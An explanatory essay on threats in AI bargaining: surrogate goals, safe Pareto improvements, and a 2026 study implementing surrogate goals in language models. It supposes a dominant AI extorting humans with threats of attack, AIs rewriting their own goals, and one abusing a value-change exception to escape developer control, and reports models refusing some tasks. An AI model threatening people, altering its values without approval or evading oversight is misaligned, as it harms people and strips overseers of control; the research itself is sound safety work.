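Moorhouse and MacAskill base their conclusions on the assumption that executed threats use a small but meaningful fraction of future resources, which they don't estimate. The fraction could be close to zero, since a threatener usually carries out a threat only after misjudging its target or committing itself too early. They say they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and that people are reluctant to publish about threats because learning about them can make threats more likely.

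In a summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. He is optimistic about trade, but with the large caveat that he has set aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which is the kind of outcome executed threats might produce.

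### Scruples and bans

People can also lose heavily even when nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that those who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so may lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. In the running example, humans get 15 units if they would never threaten to strike back and 50 if they would. People with wide moral concern can also be threatened in more ways. Alice's plans for the animals, for example, would not threaten someone who cares only about his own garden.

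Scrupulous people can still refuse Alice's demands, since refusing threatens nobody. But whenever she wrongly expects them to give in, she carries out her threat and the animals suffer. People who care about the animals may find that harder to accept than a selfish person would.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable. An AI that expected to stay the strongest would lose by accepting a ban on threats, as it would by accepting a threat-resistant rule for dividing the future, and it could use threats to resist either. Courts would also have to distinguish threats from warnings and hard bargaining, which is difficult when an AI can rewrite its own goals.

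### A harmless target

Even if nobody can prevent threats, it may be possible to make them harmless when someone carries them out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who worries about death threats. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

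Baumann calls her new concern a surrogate goal. He chose something so rare that it would hardly ever affect her other decisions. He doubts that people could change their goals like this, although he tentatively suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books may be something similar. He thinks the method is more realistic for AI systems.

Suppose the humans in the running example have their own AI, the delegate, negotiate for them. They build it to treat one harmless event as seriously as an attack. In this event, the other AI destroys 10 units of its own resources, which would leave it with 30, just as an attack would. The table compares the results in the costly-attack case, again listed as (humans, AI).

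| What happens | The AI threatens to attack | The AI threatens to destroy its own resources |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate gives in | (15, 85) | (15, 85) |
| The delegate refuses and the AI carries out its threat | (−40, 30) | (40, 30) |

The delegate bargains as if the last outcome were also (−40, 30), so Nash's formula still gives a 15/85 split. The AI can expect the same concessions as before and loses the same amount if the delegate refuses. But if bargaining breaks down, the two sides together now lose 30 of their 100 units instead of 110.

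This leaves open whether the humans should yield. If they always refuse, and the AI predicts this correctly 95 per cent of the time, the surrogate goal raises their average from 45.5 units to 49.5. If they respond to a demand for 85 by drawing lots, their average after the demand rises from −20 to about 31. If they always give in, the surrogate goal makes no difference, because the AI never has to carry out its threat.

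The surrogate goal doesn't help when attacking is profitable. After a refusal, the AI attacks because it gains from attacking, and it would not get the same gain from destroying its own resources.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a safe Pareto improvement. They consider parties who send representatives to play a game for them and can't predict how the representatives will play. Let Π(G) be the outcome if the representatives play the original game, and Π(G′) the outcome if they follow instructions to play a changed version of it. The changed version is a safe Pareto improvement if

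u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every party, with certainty.

Here u measures the payoffs by the parties' own values, even if they instruct their representatives to value outcomes differently. The change must leave nobody worse off however the representatives play, so a change that helps only on average doesn't qualify.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army to demand it or give it up, and if both send armies, they fight a devastating war. They could instead tell their representatives to choose between giving up the desert and sending an unarmed leader to demand it, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were the war. The new game has the same structure, so the representatives should make the same demands and concessions as before. When they would have gone to war, the two leaders now only disagree. Each country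 follows these instructions only if the other does too, since otherwise one could send an army against the other's unarmed leader.

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose a strategy that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because representatives who know that a clash is harmless may not fear it as much as a war. Nobody has to estimate the chance of war or decide who deserves the desert.

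Two heavily armed sides could use the same method when they honestly disagree about what is fair. In the running example, when such a pair used a lottery to respond to unfair demands, there was a one in five chance that both sides would end up at −40. They could tell their representatives to bargain as if that would still happen, but live apart peacefully if the talks failed. A breakdown would be just as likely, but they would lose 20 units instead of 180, so the average loss would fall from 36 units to 4. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another version, in which the two sides simulate a war and honour the result. It mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

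### Would each side agree to it?

An arrangement that would benefit both sides can fail if each fears that its willingness to take part will make the other bargain harder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits the program he expects to do best, given his beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can end up in conflict.

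In their example, two people want to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and these values are reversed for the second slot. The third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. If each person's program accepts only its owner's favourite slot, they don't meet. A program that can renegotiate starts by calculating what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, such as the third slot, they switch to it. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

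This could move the dispute to the question of which improvement to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks an outcome that is in both sets. Under their assumptions, a player whose program might leave him below a certain minimum can always add fallback outcomes to its set without expecting to do worse. If both players do this, both get at least the minimum.

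That minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without hurting the other. In the meeting example, the first two slots are efficient and the worse of them is worth 1 to each person, so each gets at least 1. In the running example, the efficient outcomes are the possible divisions of the 100 units. If the most extreme division gives one side everything, the minimum is zero, and the humans would get at least 0 instead of −40. They would avoid a future worse than an empty one, but they wouldn't be guaranteed anything better than an empty one. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their result can't guarantee more than the minimum, because players can hold beliefs that leave them with only that.

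The proof assumes each player is certain that the other program won't treat him worse merely because his own is willing to renegotiate, and that adding his fallback outcomes won't make it withdraw any outcome it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues find the second assumption plausible because these additions don't reward the other side for bargaining harder. They also assume that players add outcomes when this makes no difference to what they expect to get, and that adding outcomes at least as good for both never leads the rule to pick something worse for either. Finally, they assume that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs perfectly, and submit them at the same time.

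The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, is now examining these assumptions. A rival might respond to a player's use of such a program without looking at its details. One side might also commit first and tell the other. The Center adds that the current version of the program offers its fallback unconditionally, which a rival could exploit.

Safer breakdowns might also tempt people to demand more, just as insurance can make drivers careless. If both armed sides raised their demands until every negotiation failed, they would lose only 20 units each time, as long as both honoured the arrangement. But a representative built to make such demands would be dangerous against an opponent that had never joined, because a breakdown would then cause real devastation. The Center considers a condition that an agent should make the same demands as it would if it knew the other side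 wouldn't take part.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to a harmless threat as if it were a real one. They used GPT-4 to produce 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to the second threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the first.

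The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the desired responses. The third had the model complete separate steps in order: decide whether somebody was threatening to burn money, rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and respond to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth was the same but added training for the rewriting step.

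Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to the two kinds of threat. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method noticeably changed how the models responded to ordinary threats.

A surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat. A model given the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned, for instance, shouldn't campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices least, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by a little over 5, or more than 10 if the model answered without reasoning first. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on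 tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made one model, Claude 3 Opus, much worse on these tests, apparently because it refused more questions.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models were more than two years old: Claude 3 Opus and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. It often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

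Newer models should find the instructions easier to follow. But a model that understands more clearly that burning money harms nobody may find it harder to act as if it did. The researchers separated the steps partly so that this knowledge wouldn't affect the final decision, but the separation might not work with an agent that remembers the earlier steps. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from informal experience, that current models still mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

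The experiment also tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to choose between effective and pointless threats. The researchers told the models to give in to the effective ones and ignore the pointless ones, because in early trials some models never gave in and others gave in to almost anything.

### Why aim at the surrogate?

If the delegate cares equally about the attack and the harmless event, and both require the AI to destroy 10 units, the AI has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The humans could give it a reason by slightly reducing the amount it must destroy for the harmless event. If the AI had to destroy only 9 units for the same effect, Nash's formula would give it 85.5 units instead of 85. The humans would give up half a unit, which would be worthwhile if they otherwise expected the AI to carry out its threat in more than about 0.6 per cent of cases.

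The amount the AI has to destroy can be set too low or too high. If it had to destroy only 2 units, it would get 89 and have more reason to make threats. If it had to destroy 20, the surrogate threat would bring it only 80, so it would go back to threatening an attack. Baumann points out that the resources a threat requires can change over time and differ between threateners. For example, platinum might become cheap. He therefore recommends a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does.

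The delegate could instead be slightly less willing to give in to threats of real attacks, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest. But a threatener that didn't understand surrogate goals might threaten a real attack anyway, and the delegate would then be less willing to give in to a threat that can hurt the humans.

An AI might also threaten both at once. If the delegate added the two harms, it would treat a breakdown as −120 for the humans, and the formula would give the AI 120 units, more than there are to divide. Baumann suggests a surrogate that can grow, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat makes a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. In the running example, a growing surrogate would let the AI destroy 20 units for the effect of two attacks, although it can attack only once. Counting only the worse of the two harms would be safer.

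### Why believe it?

Once the AI has aimed its threat at the surrogate, the humans have a reason to cheat, because they would have 40 units if they refused and only 15 if they gave in. If the AI suspects that they will overrule the delegate, or that the delegate is only pretending to care, it will threaten a real attack instead. The humans therefore have to give up control of the decision in a way the AI can check.

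Baumann notes that someone who has already adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it. He thinks the problem may be smaller for AI systems, which might be able to simulate each other accurately or have surrogate goals from the start. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain actions. This requires less than reading another agent's code, but if a broken promise leads to a single irreversible attack, detection may come too late.

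The delegate might also try to protect its new goal. Baumann reports Yudkowsky's objection that an agent that truly cares about platinum spheres has the same reason to adopt another surrogate goal as it had to adopt the first. It might also remove the goal to avoid being a target. Baumann answers that the agent must commit to not changing its goals again, although he acknowledges that it isn't clear how it could do so.

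AI developers may have good reasons to forbid such changes altogether. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed the humans who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. An AI could try to abuse that exception to escape its developers' control, so the developers would need a reliable way to recognise a genuine surrogate goal.

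### What the threatener still takes

The main objection to surrogate goals is that the extortion continues. In the costly-attack case, the AI still gets 85 units, 35 more than it would without the power to harm, and it can use them to threaten somebody else. Baumann accepts this and offers surrogate goals as a solution only to the harm from threats that are carried out.

He also argues against trying to solve both problems with the surrogate. A change that made threats less profitable might lead threateners to punish the humans for adopting it, and the punishment would fall on what the humans originally cared about. A surrogate that leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged does not provoke such punishment. The humans could then add a policy of refusing threats, and because the surrogate would already be in place, any punishment for refusing might also fall on the harmless target.

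How much the remaining loss matters depends on what the humans value. The humans in the running example lose 70 per cent of their share when it falls from 50 units to 15. If the group that controlled a tenth of all resources lost the same proportion, it would produce 300 units of good things instead of 1,000. On a view where value stops increasing at 100 units, the group would still have everything it needed, and a working surrogate goal would protect nearly all the value it cared about. On an unbounded view, it would have lost 700 units even though nobody carried out a threat.
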